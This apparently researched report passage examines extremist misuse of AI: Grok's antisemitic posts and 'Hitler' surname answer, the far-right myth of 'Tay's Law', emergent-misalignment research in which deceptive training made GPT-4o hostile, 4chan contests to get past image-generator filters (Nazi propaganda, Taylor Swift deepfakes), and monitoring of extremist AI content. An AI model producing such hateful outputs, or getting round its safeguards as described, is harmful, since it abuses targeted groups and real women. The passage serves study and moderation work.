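The dates also make the faulty instructions less convincing as the whole cause, though they probably made an existing tendency much worse. The sixteen hours before Tuesday evening began only early that day, but Axios quotes a Grok reply from 5 July that already repeated critics' complaints about an "overrepresentation" that filled content with progressive ideology. Reichlin-Melnick pointed out that the phrase "every damn time" had also appeared in Grok's output before. In May, its output had expressed scepticism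 that the Nazis murdered six million Jews, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

### How the meme got into Grok 4

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the posts. Within days, users found that its most expensive version, at $300 a month, gave its surname as "Hitler". Tech Issues Today collected their reports, including one user's statement that people had replicated the answer repeatedly.

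xAI said in a 15 July statement, which Willison (2025) also quoted, that Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname because it doesn't have one. The search returned the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok 4 based its answer on that. The company then added a line to the system prompt telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This change is consistent with xAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. The explanation is plausible because there was little else online that week about Grok and names.

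Grok 4 could repeat the meme without being trained on it, because it could find the meme online while composing an answer. Users had prompted an older model into making a joke, other users and journalists had copied the joke across the web, and Grok 4 then retrieved it and treated it as a fact about itself. The pages it could find presumably included articles condemning the posts. The same loop could also happen more slowly if developers train future models on text that includes the meme, though the surname episode is not evidence of that.

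For someone who collects offensive AI outputs, the answer "Hitler" to a question about surnames is better than anything users extracted on 8 July. The question was innocent and nobody had goaded the model, so the answer seems to reveal its real views.

### Tay's Law

For *Navigating Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2023) monitored Twitter, Gab, 4chan, the darknet and far-right publications between April and July 2023. They found users repeating what the far right calls Tay's Law: "any sufficiently advanced AI will inevitably become a white supremacist". These users still treated Tay as the standard example seven years after it went offline.

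The belief rests on the idea that machines are logical. According to Koblentz-Stenzler (2024), in *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, those who hold it reason that a logical machine will reach far-right conclusions by itself, so if it disagrees with the far right, a company must have interfered with it.

Extremists who believe that chatbots are censored to hide the truth treat a hateful output as a moment when the machine got free and told the truth. They treat a refusal as proof of censorship and are suspicious even of a balanced answer, so no reply could count against their belief. In 2023, users ran their own "research" by putting political questions to ChatGPT and posting the replies as evidence of bias, and many of them blamed Jews for the supposed censorship. An article on the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer accused Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,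 of wanting regulation so that Jews could keep a monopoly on AI.

Users of /pol/ drew Tay as a young woman in a Nazi uniform with the Microsoft logo in her hair. Know Your Meme records that the character became more popular after Microsoft started modifying the bot. This fits the theory that offensive outputs are more valuable as trophies when the company resists them.

Torba did a good deal to promote the idea. In early 2023 he complained that every language model he had tried had a liberal, "globalist" and satanic worldview. He wrote that AI without restrictions "starts talking about taboo truths no one wants to hear", and that Silicon Valley was spending billions to prevent this. He had a business reason to argue this, because he wanted "uncensored" models made for right-wing users. Gab has since launched several chatbots, including one with Tay's name and picture.

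Some believers didn't act as though the law were true. If every advanced AI became a white supremacist by itself, nobody would need to teach it, but several recommended open-weight models that they could retrain to share their views. Others urged people to keep using ChatGPT so that far-right opinions would get into its training data.

The monitoring consists of quoted examples, so it cannot show how many people on the far right believe in Tay's Law and how many are joking. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner also accept that safeguards sometimes introduced political bias, that conservatives had legitimate complaints about it, and that OpenAI adjusted its models in response. This bias helps make the law persuasive, but it does not follow that an unbiased model would express Nazi views.

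In *When AI goes full Nazi*, the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, wrote that Grok's "MechaHitler" posts in 2025 were obvious parodies, but that white supremacists were taking other replies seriously, "as a revelation of truth". It partly blamed the way companies market chatbots as sources of knowledge, and pointed out that "to grok" is slang for understanding something deeply. The institute gave no count or examples of these reactions, so this is an informed impression, but it matches what the 2023 monitoring found.

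Ordinary users had made a milder version of the same mistake with Tay. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about it, each from a different person, and found many who thought it accurately reflected society. These users took Tay's output as proof that people are awful, and /pol/ took it as proof that Hitler was right, but it was not good evidence for either claim.

### Testing Tay's Law

Language models can produce white supremacist text, and they do so more easily when their safeguards are weaker. Tay's Law is the stronger claim that models would end up producing such text if people didn't intervene, and the evidence for that is poor.

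Users had steered these models toward offensive answers. Tay avoided an antisemitic remark until the user dictated it. The question under Torba's post assumed that Jews were a problem. On the day of Grok 4's release, someone asked Grok which group was primarily responsible for mass migration to the West and demanded a one-word answer. The Intercept reported that Grok answered "Jews". That answer was antisemitic and a serious failure, but the question ruled out any reply that disputed its premise. If a determined user can get such answers from a model whether or not it has a hidden ideology, the answers are not evidence of one.

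The surname remark needed no steering from users, which makes it the best evidence for the belief that Grok was thinking for itself. But Grok was working under a system prompt, and system prompts can produce strange political statements without any help from users. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. One user who asked about a pitcher's pay got a paragraph about attacks on farmers. xAI blamed an unauthorised instruction. A remark that users did not steer can therefore come from Grok's instructions and is not proof of independent thought.

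The instructions that xAI identified did more than lift restrictions on Grok. They told the model to be provocative and to match the people around it, which is closer to assigning it a role than to letting it speak freely. Believers who argue that xAI only lifted restrictions can cite one of Grok's posts from 8 July, which credited Musk's recent changes with having "dialed down the woke filters". But Grok generated that sentence in the same way as all its others, so it is not a reliable report on how the software worked.

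The material came from training text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet, so he was not surprised that Grok could produce toxic content. The same text contains many other views, which a model can also imitate. In 2022, an engineer trained a language model on /pol/ posts, and it wrote like a /pol/ user as a result.

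Musk's experience with Grok fits poorly with Tay's Law. He wanted an "anti-woke" chatbot and had every opportunity to build one, yet he spent months complaining that Grok leaned left. Before the July changes, Grok's outputs had named him as the top spreader of misinformation on X. On 13 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he blamed the internet, which he said contained a vast amount of left-wing nonsense and much less from the right. He may be wrong about the proportions, but if Tay's Law were true, he should not have had to push a lightly restricted chatbot to the right.

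XiaoIce seems to be another counterexample, though a weak one. It used technology similar to Tay's and reached millions of people without producing Nazi rhetoric, but it ran mainly on Chinese networks that were less public and more heavily censored, which a believer would call a restriction.

The research finding closest to Tay's Law is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. None of the examples concerned politics. The researchers then asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. About a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, compared with almost none from the original model. Some proposed that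 AI should enslave humanity, and some named leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests.

Two comparisons in the study are evidence against the far right's view, although the result resembles its prediction that a small nudge would produce a Nazi sympathiser. When the examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it to teach a computer security class, the model did not turn hostile. Betley and colleagues also tested models that they had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, which is roughly what Tay's Law means by removing the censorship, and those gave far fewer hostile answers to the open-ended questions. The deceit in the examples apparently made the difference. A plausible interpretation is that the model learned to play a villain, and that villains in its training text tend to admire Hitler. If so, the hostile answers reflect an association between Nazism and evil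 rather than an endorsement of Nazism.

No one has shown that emergent misalignment caused Grok's posts. xAI blamed Grok's instructions rather than its training, and if it did train Grok on the "politically incorrect" statements that Musk collected in June, the effect is unknown. Udupa (2026) argues in *Grok and the right-wing incursion of generative AI* that a chatbot's output reflects political choices about which data to train on and which values to build in. This applies to polite chatbots as much as to offensive ones, so a jailbreak or a bad update does not reveal the opinions of an underlying AI free of those choices.

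### What two famous cases can support

The two cases show that people with no special skills can get a major company's public chatbot to post Nazi material within hours, and that a community may keep using the result for years. Users worked to produce this behaviour in Tay, but in Grok they amplified it after it had started.

The Tay and Grok cases don't show how often this happens, because people remember them for being extreme. The Intercept lists lesser cases, such as Zo, Tay's successor at Microsoft, which answered a question about healthcare by calling the Quran violent, and Meta's BlenderBot, which in 2022 called it "not implausible" that Jews control the economy. Few people remember either case. Trolls' failed attacks on chatbots are even less likely to make the news.

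There is also no evidence in either case of how the posts affected the people who read them. Torba was delighted, but he had held his views for years. To find out whether Grok's posts persuaded anyone, researchers would need to know who saw them and what those people believed before and after. The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, predicted on the day that the posts would "amplify and encourage" antisemitism on X, according to the Independent.

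The cause of Tay's and Grok's offensive outputs remains partly unclear because the companies hold the best evidence, which would reveal more than screenshots can. Microsoft could have compared Tay's tweets with the messages that came before them and counted how many were repetition. xAI could do the same for every time Grok used "every damn time", before and after the faulty update.

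## Case histories: contests to defeat image generators on 4chan

An image generator shows its output only to the user, who decides whether to share it, whereas Tay and Grok posted their worst replies in public. Twice within four months, 4chan users made creating and sharing offensive images a group activity. In autumn 2023, people on /pol/ made Nazi and antisemitic pictures with Microsoft's Bing generator and organised to spread them. In January 2024, sexualised fakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X, and researchers traced them to a recurring 4chan challenge.

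### The Bing threads, autumn 2023

Microsoft launched Image Creator, part of its Bing search engine, in March 2023. In late September it began moving the tool to OpenAI's more capable DALL-E 3 model, and on 3 October it opened the new version to all Bing users for free. Within days, 4chan users were recruiting helpers with the invitation "We're making propaganda for fun. Join us, it's comfy," according to 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*.

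Many of the threads were titled "Memetic Warfare General". Kaplan (2023) writes in *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery and other "propaganda"* that the opening posts usually contained a link to the generator, a warning that some words would get people temporarily locked out, and instructions to save the best pictures, edit them and share them beyond 4chan.

Users seem to have divided the work without anyone assigning jobs. Some opened threads and pasted in the standard instructions. Others wrote guides, including one that compared good and bad AI memes. According to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), it advised users to make memes funny, provocative and easy to understand, and to include a "redpilling message". In far-right slang, to redpill people is to convert them by showing them a supposed hidden truth. A larger group made pictures and posted them as replies.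 Others added captions that made the pictures look like political campaign material and posted them on Telegram, Instagram and X, and a few promised to keep an archive. One person could do several of these jobs, and someone who was bad at making pictures could still repost them.

The scale is uncertain. Bellingcat found 254 posts on /pol/ that mentioned the generator's address in the first days of October. Kaplan found that users shared the link just over 300 times between late September and 10 November, in threads with at least 100,000 replies. The two probably counted different things, since it is unlikely that nearly all the links appeared in the first week. Many of the replies contained what looked like an AI image, but Kaplan gives no total for the images.

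The pictures included Orthodox Jewish men carrying out the 9/11 attacks and a mock Pixar poster that turned the Holocaust into a children's film. DALL-E 3 was unusually good at copying company logos, so the poster carried convincing ones for Pixar and its owner, Disney. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, users focused more on Jews. Some also boasted of making "Pro-Jewish and Pro-Israel propaganda", apparently to inflame arguments about the war in Gaza. Such material, which depends on hiding or faking its source, is called black propaganda.

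The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tracked some of the pictures to X. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, 43 images from the campaign received 2.2 million views there between 5 October and 16 November. More than half of the posts came from verified accounts, whose owners pay X a monthly fee and get priority in other people's feeds. One of these accounts, with about 220,000 followers, posted the same mock film poster twice and got roughly 384,000 views. The most widely shared post got more than half a million views even though X had limited its visibility. A few large accounts therefore spread much of the material, while the thousands of replies on /pol/ mostly gave them more images to choose from. The CCDH's total leaves out pictures that attracted almost no attention.

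The CCDH reported 66 of the posts as hate speech on 7 December. X had acted on three by the following Monday, deleting one and limiting the visibility of two.

Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2024), in *From Memes to Mainstream*, saw the same purpose in their monitoring of the far right, where users increasingly aimed AI memes at mainstream audiences and made them look harmless. ADL's *Propaganda for Fun*, whose title echoes the 4chan invitation, notes that people all over the world can contribute to such a campaign. It also describes a white supremacist group in Michigan that rented roadside billboards. One showed an apparently AI-made mountain range with Hitler's face hidden in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been discreet enough to get past its filters. The picture shows that such material can spread well beyond chan boards, though no evidence connects it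 to the Bing threads.

Microsoft said in October that it was adding guardrails and filters. OpenAI said that Microsoft ran its own safety measures for DALL-E 3. Bellingcat tested the generator that week and concluded that Microsoft had improved the generator's abilities more than its moderation. The threads were still active five weeks later. In December, Microsoft told The Washington Post that people who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access, but it did not say how many people had lost access.

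### The Taylor Swift images, January 2024

The research firm Graphika traced the Swift images to a 4chan community that made a game of creating lewd and sometimes violent pictures of famous women. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reports that users had spent weeks holding daily competitions to get past the filters on popular image generators. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) describes a thread that listed DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator as targets. Its organisers wished participants luck and asked them to share what worked.

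The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January. Such images reportedly reached Telegram on 17 January and X a day later. They went viral on 24 January. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites 404 Media's finding that a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women had shared the same pictures a day before they spread widely on X, and that its members used a free Microsoft generator.

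This route is probable but not certain, because the dates show only the order in which explicit AI pictures of Swift appeared in each place and do not trace a single file. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* (2024) noted that the viral pictures carried the watermark of an old website for fake celebrity nudes. The Daily Mail reported that a site of this kind had posted Swift images on 15 January, so the pictures may have passed through such a site between 4chan and Telegram.

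The most prominent post on X had more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, and stayed up for about 17 hours. NBC reported over 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours. Neither report explains the difference, but the journalists may have looked at different posts or checked the counter at different times. Both figures may include repeat views by the same person.

Outrage over the post helped the images reach more people. As people discussed it, others copied the images, and "Taylor Swift AI" trended in some regions, which promoted the images to users who had not been looking for them. Swift's fans tried to bury them under ordinary pictures. X blocked searches for her name for several days, and Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* reported that their spread slowed only then.

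Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the story spreading widely. The following week, 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that the company had added more protections to Designer. OpenAI denied that the images came from its products, but the denial quoted in CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* covered only ChatGPT and OpenAI's own service for software developers, not Microsoft products that run on an OpenAI model. On 30 January, 4chan users were still asking for fakes of Swift, at least one of them violent, though she was not the community's most frequent target.

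### How the two cases differ

The /pol/ users set out to make propaganda and wrote down whom they wanted to reach and on which platforms. Their pictures promoted beliefs that users of the board had held for years. The challenge participants had no comparable plan. They wanted to see who could generate a forbidden picture, and there is no sign that they meant it for a mass audience. Members of the Telegram group joked that the attention on X might get the group shut down.

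Yet the game reached far more people than the campaign did. NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* counted a couple of dozen or more distinct Swift images. One post of these images drew about 20 times as many views in 17 hours as the CCDH's 43 images did in six weeks, or about 12 times as many by NBC's lower figure. Swift's fame and X's slowness explain the difference better than anything the makers did.

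The harm differed too, because the Swift fakes abused a real woman whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

### Were users trying to beat the safeguards?

Graphika analyst Cristina López G. said that the "challenge" of getting round safeguards motivated this community, and that its members saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'".

Anyone who wanted only a sexual picture could have used an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion, without having to get past a company's safeguards. The challenge instead sent people to the products of large companies that were trying to stop them. This would make sense if they wanted the pictures as trophies for defeating the safeguards.

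People may have used Microsoft's tools for more ordinary reasons, such as convenience. The tools were free and worked in a browser, while running a model at home takes some technical confidence and a decent graphics card. The hosted tools also made better pictures. In October 2023, Bellingcat found that competitors, including Stable Diffusion, usually handled complicated requests less well than DALL-E 3. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites research showing that Stable Diffusion models readily produce sexual images but are worse at depicting a particular named person without extra training. Somebody who wanted a convincing picture of one singer might have chosen a Microsoft tool for its quality and put up with the safeguards.

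Users may also have wanted praise of any kind, whether for beating the filter or for the picture itself. One user in the thread wrote "beautiful gen anon", where "gen" means a generated image and "anon" an anonymous user, praising the picture without mentioning the filter. Another complained that a request had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude. That user may have been disappointed that the safeguard had worked, or only that the picture was not the one they wanted.

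López G.'s description is an expert's summary of a community, and the published accounts do not include how many members shared the motive. But the competitions were explicit and held daily, and the instructions were about getting past filters, so the contest was surely part of the appeal for some participants. It is much less clear whether it was the main reason for most of them.

The Bing threads show less evidence that users valued the images as trophies for defeating a generator's restrictions. Users chose a generator with a reputation for weak restrictions, and one complained about how "censored" its competitor Midjourney had become. One document in the threads expressed the hope that people would collect enough images "to produce these memes on our own machines without relying on Bing". Someone who mainly wanted to defeat restrictions would have little use for a private generator that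 never refuses. Some pictures did feature Bing's logo, which suggests that a few users also enjoyed embarrassing Microsoft.

### What has changed since 2024

By July 2024, people could buy ways to bypass image generators' safeguards. That month, Microsoft found someone using a customer's stolen access code to make sexualised images of celebrities, and more stolen codes then appeared on an anonymous message board known for hateful material. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members built the tools, others sold access, often at several price levels, and customers made the images. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and seized a website the network relied on. Some members responded by posting the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online, and others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members.

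Paying for access takes little skill, so these customers presumably cared more about the pictures than about winning. But Microsoft's investigators say the customers also reworded refused requests themselves and exchanged advice, much as people had in the 4chan challenge.

A bigger change has been the move to open-weight models. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026), which covers fakes of female competitors at that year's Winter Olympics, describes 4chan users sharing small add-on files known as LoRAs. A user makes one by training a model on photographs of a particular woman. Anyone who downloads the file can add it to a model at home and produce as many fakes of her as they like. López G. attributes the change partly to easier tools and partly to tighter restrictions on mainstream ones. She said in CyberScoop's *From fake nudes to fake quotes* (2026) that users are now "trading the ability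 to generate infinite outputs".

Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexualised fakes posted on 4chan's Adult Requests board over 41 days in early 2026. Detection software attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open-weight model. The researchers saw only a few cases of people bypassing the restrictions on general-purpose products.

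The contests have changed with the tools and now test what someone can do to a woman's photograph. CyberScoop describes a pattern in which one person posts a sexualised image and asks others to post theirs in return. On Adult Requests, people without the skills to alter a photograph post one and wait for someone else to do it. Posters still sometimes call a request a challenge, and some makers publish a menu of effects with rules for customers. *High risk, small platforms* (Oehmig, 2026) counts 777 uses of "wiz" or "wizard", the usual compliment for a maker, in 7,616 4chan posts about such images.

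The activity did not fade once people could get the same pictures without having to defeat safeguards, which weakens the idea that the safeguards were the main attraction. But nobody has followed individual users from 2024 to 2026, so the people who came for the contest may have left and been replaced by others who only wanted the pictures.

Images from 4chan still reach a wider public through Telegram and, increasingly, X, López G. told CyberScoop. When the Swift images spread, no US federal law prohibited fakes of this kind. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* explains that distributing such fakes has been a federal crime since the Take It Down Act of 2025.

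## Monitoring: what extremist channels make and why

Tay, Grok and the 4chan contests made the news because they were extreme. To learn what extremist communities usually make with AI, researchers monitor their channels for weeks or months and sort what members post. Most of what they have found is propaganda, and a small part is trophies. Much of the propaganda celebrates mass killers in scenes that look harmless.

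### How monitoring works

For *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue spent six months following "slop jihad", their name for cheap AI-made content that supports jihadist groups or celebrates jihadist attacks. They used research accounts that viewed videos but did not otherwise interact with them. They searched for the names of well-known attackers and preachers and noted which accounts came up. Once a research account had viewed five such videos, TikTok began recommending more without further searches. The team collected 150 videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total.

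They then put each account and video into a category. An account's category depended on how much its posts centred on jihadist groups, ideologues and attackers. Usernames, profile pictures and biographies helped distinguish Islamic State supporters from people who simply admire killers. Finally, the researchers inferred what each kind of maker wanted.

Macdonald and Czerwinsky's comparison of four kinds of extremist comes from a larger report, *Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence*. The VOX-Pol Institute published it jointly with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content. Some earlier researchers documented what extremists did with AI, while others started from what each tool could do and worked out who might want it. VOX-Pol says the new report tries to combine the two approaches by starting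 from observed use and looking for patterns that apply more widely. VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026) describes the evidence as "extensive empirical research". In their summary, Macdonald and Czerwinsky call some kinds of picture "common" or "widespread" without giving numbers, so the comparison is more useful for seeing what kinds of material each group makes than how much.

All these studies depend on which channels researchers choose to watch. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by the German deradicalisation organisation Violence Prevention Network, concentrates on three Instagram accounts: a far-right one with 24,000 followers, an Islamist one with about 1,600, and one that promotes conspiracy theories to more than 410,000. An account that relies heavily on AI makes a good example, but it may be very different from others in its scene. The organisation itself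 notes that the Islamist account uses far fewer real photographs and videos than is usual in its scene.

Counting everything an account posts gives a better measure of how much of its output is AI-made. In *Exploiting the Algorithm*, Sibley and Bowes examined posts on X by seven British far-right groups and activists in the first months of 2025. Of 4,664 posts, they found 62 items, about 1.3%, that AI had made or probably made. None of the seven used AI in much more than 2% of its posts. The researchers also chose these accounts by hand. AI video tools have improved a lot since then, so the share could be higher now.

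It is also hard to tell whether a picture was made by AI. A few of the images that Sibley and Bowes found carried a Grok label, but most had nothing to identify them, and the Violence Prevention Network says only that its images are "presumed" to be AI-made. People are more likely to recognise a clumsy AI picture than a good one, so monitoring may make extremist AI content look sloppier than it is.

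Motives are even harder to determine, because researchers usually have to infer them from the outside. Pugnana found TikTok videos in which AI-made cartoon vegetables torture and kill one another. A few copied the opening of Islamic State videos, and in one a carrot caliph promised that "the Carrot State will rise again". Some of these clips carried hashtags that Islamic State supporters use. Pugnana concludes that the makers were copying a style and were not committed supporters, even though the clips look like propaganda for the group.

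Pugnana also warns that such videos may draw young viewers towards radicalisation, and some newspapers reported this as an established effect. The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI 'slop' to 'brain rot'* pointed out that the work included no experiment, sample of children or control group. Observing TikTok can establish that the videos exist, but not how they affect viewers.

Researchers learn more about motives when members explain themselves. Graphika's *Close to the Edge*, which covers November 2025 to April 2026, examined AI videos that seemed to promote the violent group 764. Neither the people who made the videos nor 764's members considered the makers part of the group. The makers were turning 764 into a silly meme. A researcher who coded only the videos would probably have counted them as the group's recruitment material.

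### Four kinds of imagery

Jihadist groups use lions and masked riders in AI images to avoid showing gore or human faces. Gore can trigger a platform's security systems, and Salafi Islam, the strict movement that these groups claim to represent, does not permit pictures of human faces. Lions also recall well-known phrases from official Islamic State propaganda. According to VOX-Pol, other pictures show armed horsemen and pickup trucks to suggest military strength, or people at prayer to create a reflective mood.

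The Islamist account in the Violence Prevention Network study is less cryptic. It posts animated films, some several minutes long, with dramatic music and lone heroes. Several show a huge resistance movement rising against the German state. With a video generator, an account with 1,600 followers can show crowds of protesters it couldn't gather in person, and the network's team thinks that looking like a large movement is part of the attraction.

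Far-right pictures mainly flatter the in-group or attack other people. The German Instagram account shows proud blond families, devoted mothers and muscular men, but it shows migrants and political opponents sneering or threatening. A shop sells some of the designs as stickers. In Britain, supporters of the anti-Muslim activist Tommy Robinson posted pictures of him as King Arthur and Robin Hood, and later as a political prisoner like Nelson Mandela. The accounts that Sibley and Bowes studied also used AI to attack people. Of the 62 items, 25 were anti-migrant and nine were anti-Muslim.

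The other type turns mass killers into lovable characters. VOX-Pol describes pictures of the Christchurch mosque attacker riding a child's pink bicycle, and of other far-right terrorists dancing, working as DJs or watching sport. Usually, a number on the picture shows how many people the man murdered. Without it, a viewer who didn't recognise him would not know that the picture concerned terrorism.

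Incel material is hard to separate from that of the nihilistic networks. Graphika includes some incel communities in the "Edgesphere", a loose subculture whose members use the name themselves and hide cruelty behind ironic jokes. One Edgesphere AI video re-enacts the 2014 attack in Isla Vista, California, by a man many incels revere, while a voice repeats that "this is retribution". Others animate real women and girls who were raped or murdered and make them say they deserved it. Some of these use an incel insult that denies women are fully human. These animations mainly humiliate the victims, unlike the far-right pictures, which mostly celebrate a killer.

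The nihilistic networks also make crude memes, many of them about school shooters. GNET describes these networks as held together much more by a shared style than by shared beliefs, which helps explain why they borrow imagery from everyone. In the videos Graphika collected, killers put on makeup, play with animals or fall in love with one another. Fans wrote that such clips made the killers feel "real". Some fans were small children, or not yet born, when the attacks took place.

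Graphika also found videos in these networks that ridiculed attackers who had killed nobody, marking them with "-0". These on-screen scores fit the theory that some communities treat violence as a contest. But many commenters admired the attackers in these videos despite their low scores.

### One joke for several movements

Some of the same jokes appear in all these communities. Lucini (2026), in *An ‘Ode to Violence’*, monitored three online scenes: the far right, the True Crime Community and supporters of jihadist groups. All three used Viggle, an app that animates a photograph by copying the movements in a video. They made famous attackers dance, often at the site of the attack and beside the death toll. The choice of attacker varied by scene. The far right preferred the Christchurch attacker and added a symbol for the religion of his victims, while the True Crime Community favoured school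 shooters.

ISD divides the makers of slop jihad into three groups. "Purists" support Islamic State or al-Qaeda and turn official propaganda into cartoons, hoping people outside their circles will share them. A second group, an offshoot of the True Crime Community, idolises men who killed Christians and presents the killings as revenge for attacks on Muslims. The third group consists of trolls who want attention and don't much care which killer they use to get it. All three watch and repost one another's videos.

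ISD found a clip with 187,000 views that used a popular template to seat the organiser of the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka next to the Christchurch attacker in a football crowd. The first man organised the murder of Christians and the second murdered Muslims, so their ideologies should make them enemies. The pairing makes sense if the audience admires the killing itself. Lucini and ISD both conclude that celebrating violence has become more important than ideology in this material.

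That conclusion may partly result from the search method. ISD searched for attackers' names and counted videos that featured an attacker or ideologue. People who post about attackers are more likely than other supporters to be interested in killing. A search for religious arguments or news from the front would have found different people. The lions and prayer scenes in VOX-Pol's comparison suggest that more traditional jihadist propaganda continues alongside the slop.

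The dancing videos mostly leave out the attackers' beliefs, but viewers can learn about them through the comments. Lucini found viewers asking which attack a video referred to and other users directing them to information about it. These exchanges could lead viewers from the joke to the ideology, though asking a question shows only curiosity. Viewers in the True Crime Community also asked for videos of particular killers, and some makers took requests.

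### Hateful songs

AI music tools such as Suno and Udio turn a short description into a finished song with vocals. *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) found thousands of posts on /pol/ devoted to making propaganda music after these tools appeared in late 2023. Users posted their songs and asked for criticism, and a beginner unhappy with a melody got advice about rhymes and instruments.

Few of the people making these songs wrote their own lyrics, since a chatbot could write them with less effort. They then produced the same lyrics in several styles, including rock, country and classical, and made songs in languages from Dutch to Arabic. Extremist music used to be mostly in a few genres, such as far-right rock, so people generally had to go looking for it, but a racist country song can reach someone who only wanted country music. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote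 Hate* describes a "vast library" of songs made with Suno by extremists as well as trolls. AI songs also circulated around the 2024 UK riots.

The songs' purpose is unusually clear because the makers discussed it. One user described the plan as "make songs, make videos for them, upload to YouTube". Another thought the best publicity would be an outraged response from a popular TikTok user. At least one song urged lonely, suicidal listeners to attack crowded places.

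Some makers seemed to be mainly entertaining themselves. Lopes quotes two users who had stopped listening to anything but their own AI songs. Lopes worries that this draws people further into an extremist world, which is plausible, but these two users were already making hateful songs when they described the habit.

In threads about AI songs, /pol/ users boasted about how quickly the songs were made, and one claimed that ten seconds was enough to beat anything on the radio. Under the scarcity theory, memes earn status because they take skill, so users should look down on a song that a machine produced in seconds. The boasts are only weak evidence against the theory, because the tools were new and anyone who thought AI songs worthless had little reason to visit those threads.

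### Which of these outputs are trophies

The clearest trophies in this monitoring come from Grok. Graphika saw Edgesphere users trick it into making false and abusive claims about Elon Musk and pictures of him as an SS officer or a mass shooter. The joke depends on the pictures coming from Musk's own company, since anyone could make similar ones with other software.

| Material | Main use | Reason for classifying it this way |
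|---|---|---|
| Grok outputs insulting Musk | Trophy | The joke depends on which model made them |
| Jihadist lions, riders and prayer scenes | Propaganda | They carry a message to followers, who need not know that AI made them |
| Killers dancing or in cute scenes | Propaganda | They entertain fans and work equally well from any tool |
| Clips that mock murder victims | Propaganda | They amuse one group and intimidate or insult another |
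| Hateful songs from /pol/ | Mostly propaganda | Makers planned to spread them, though they also showed them off to one another |

People can get past a safeguard because they want the output, without treating it as a trophy. Many of the videos that Graphika studied were made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and users exchanged tips on getting it to depict killers. But the finished videos praised the killers and showed no sign that their makers cared about having beaten OpenAI. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, and Graphika had already seen some users trying Chinese tools and Google's Veo 3. Users who switch tools this easily probably care more about having the videos than about beating a safeguard.

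The vegetable videos are the hardest to classify. Those with Islamic State slogans could count as propaganda because they entertain, but their makers may have wanted only views.

### Why harmless-looking images get past moderation

According to VOX-Pol, many of the rules that platforms and AI developers write concentrate on obvious names and slogans, or on a narrow set of harms such as weapons, attack planning, direct incitement and explicit propaganda. The picture of the man smiling on a pink bicycle, with a two-digit number, contains none of these. To see what is wrong with it, a moderator must recognise the man and know how many people he killed.

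A jihadist lion is even harder for a moderator to recognize as extremist, because its meaning comes from the religious chant that plays with it. AI-made versions of Hitler's speeches are also hard to moderate, because they rarely call for violence. One clip on X put an English version of a 1935 speech over real wartime film. According to GNET, it had almost eight million views and was still available in October 2025, about 20 months after it was posted.

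A video generator may also handle only part of the finished product. It receives a photograph of a man and a request to make him dance. The maker can add the number of victims afterwards in another program and write the caption on TikTok. A safeguard on the generator would have to recognise the man's face, because blocking every request to animate a stranger would block most of what people use the app for.

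Some makers deliberately adapt their content. Graphika followed a series of Russian videos in which AI versions of popular streamers attacked Central Asian and Black migrants. Later videos replaced the beatings with hugs and handshakes. Graphika thinks the makers wanted both to avoid moderation and to make fun of the violence. Regular viewers knew the hugs stood for beatings, so the milder videos could carry the same message.

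Lucini suggests that platforms look for combinations of clues, such as an attacker's face together with a number or place connected with the attack. This would catch many of the dancing videos, but also news reports and memorials that show the same faces, numbers and places, so a person would still have to judge the tone. Macdonald and Czerwinsky similarly want developers to test models against the habits of each movement rather than against one general category of violent extremism.

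Of the 71 TikTok accounts that ISD identified, 42 were still active on 2 September 2026, and all were gone by 8 September, the day ISD published its findings. TikTok's existing rules were apparently broad enough for it to remove the accounts once somebody had found them. For videos that openly celebrate named terrorists, detection may be a harder problem than poorly written rules.

### Doubts about AI inside the movements

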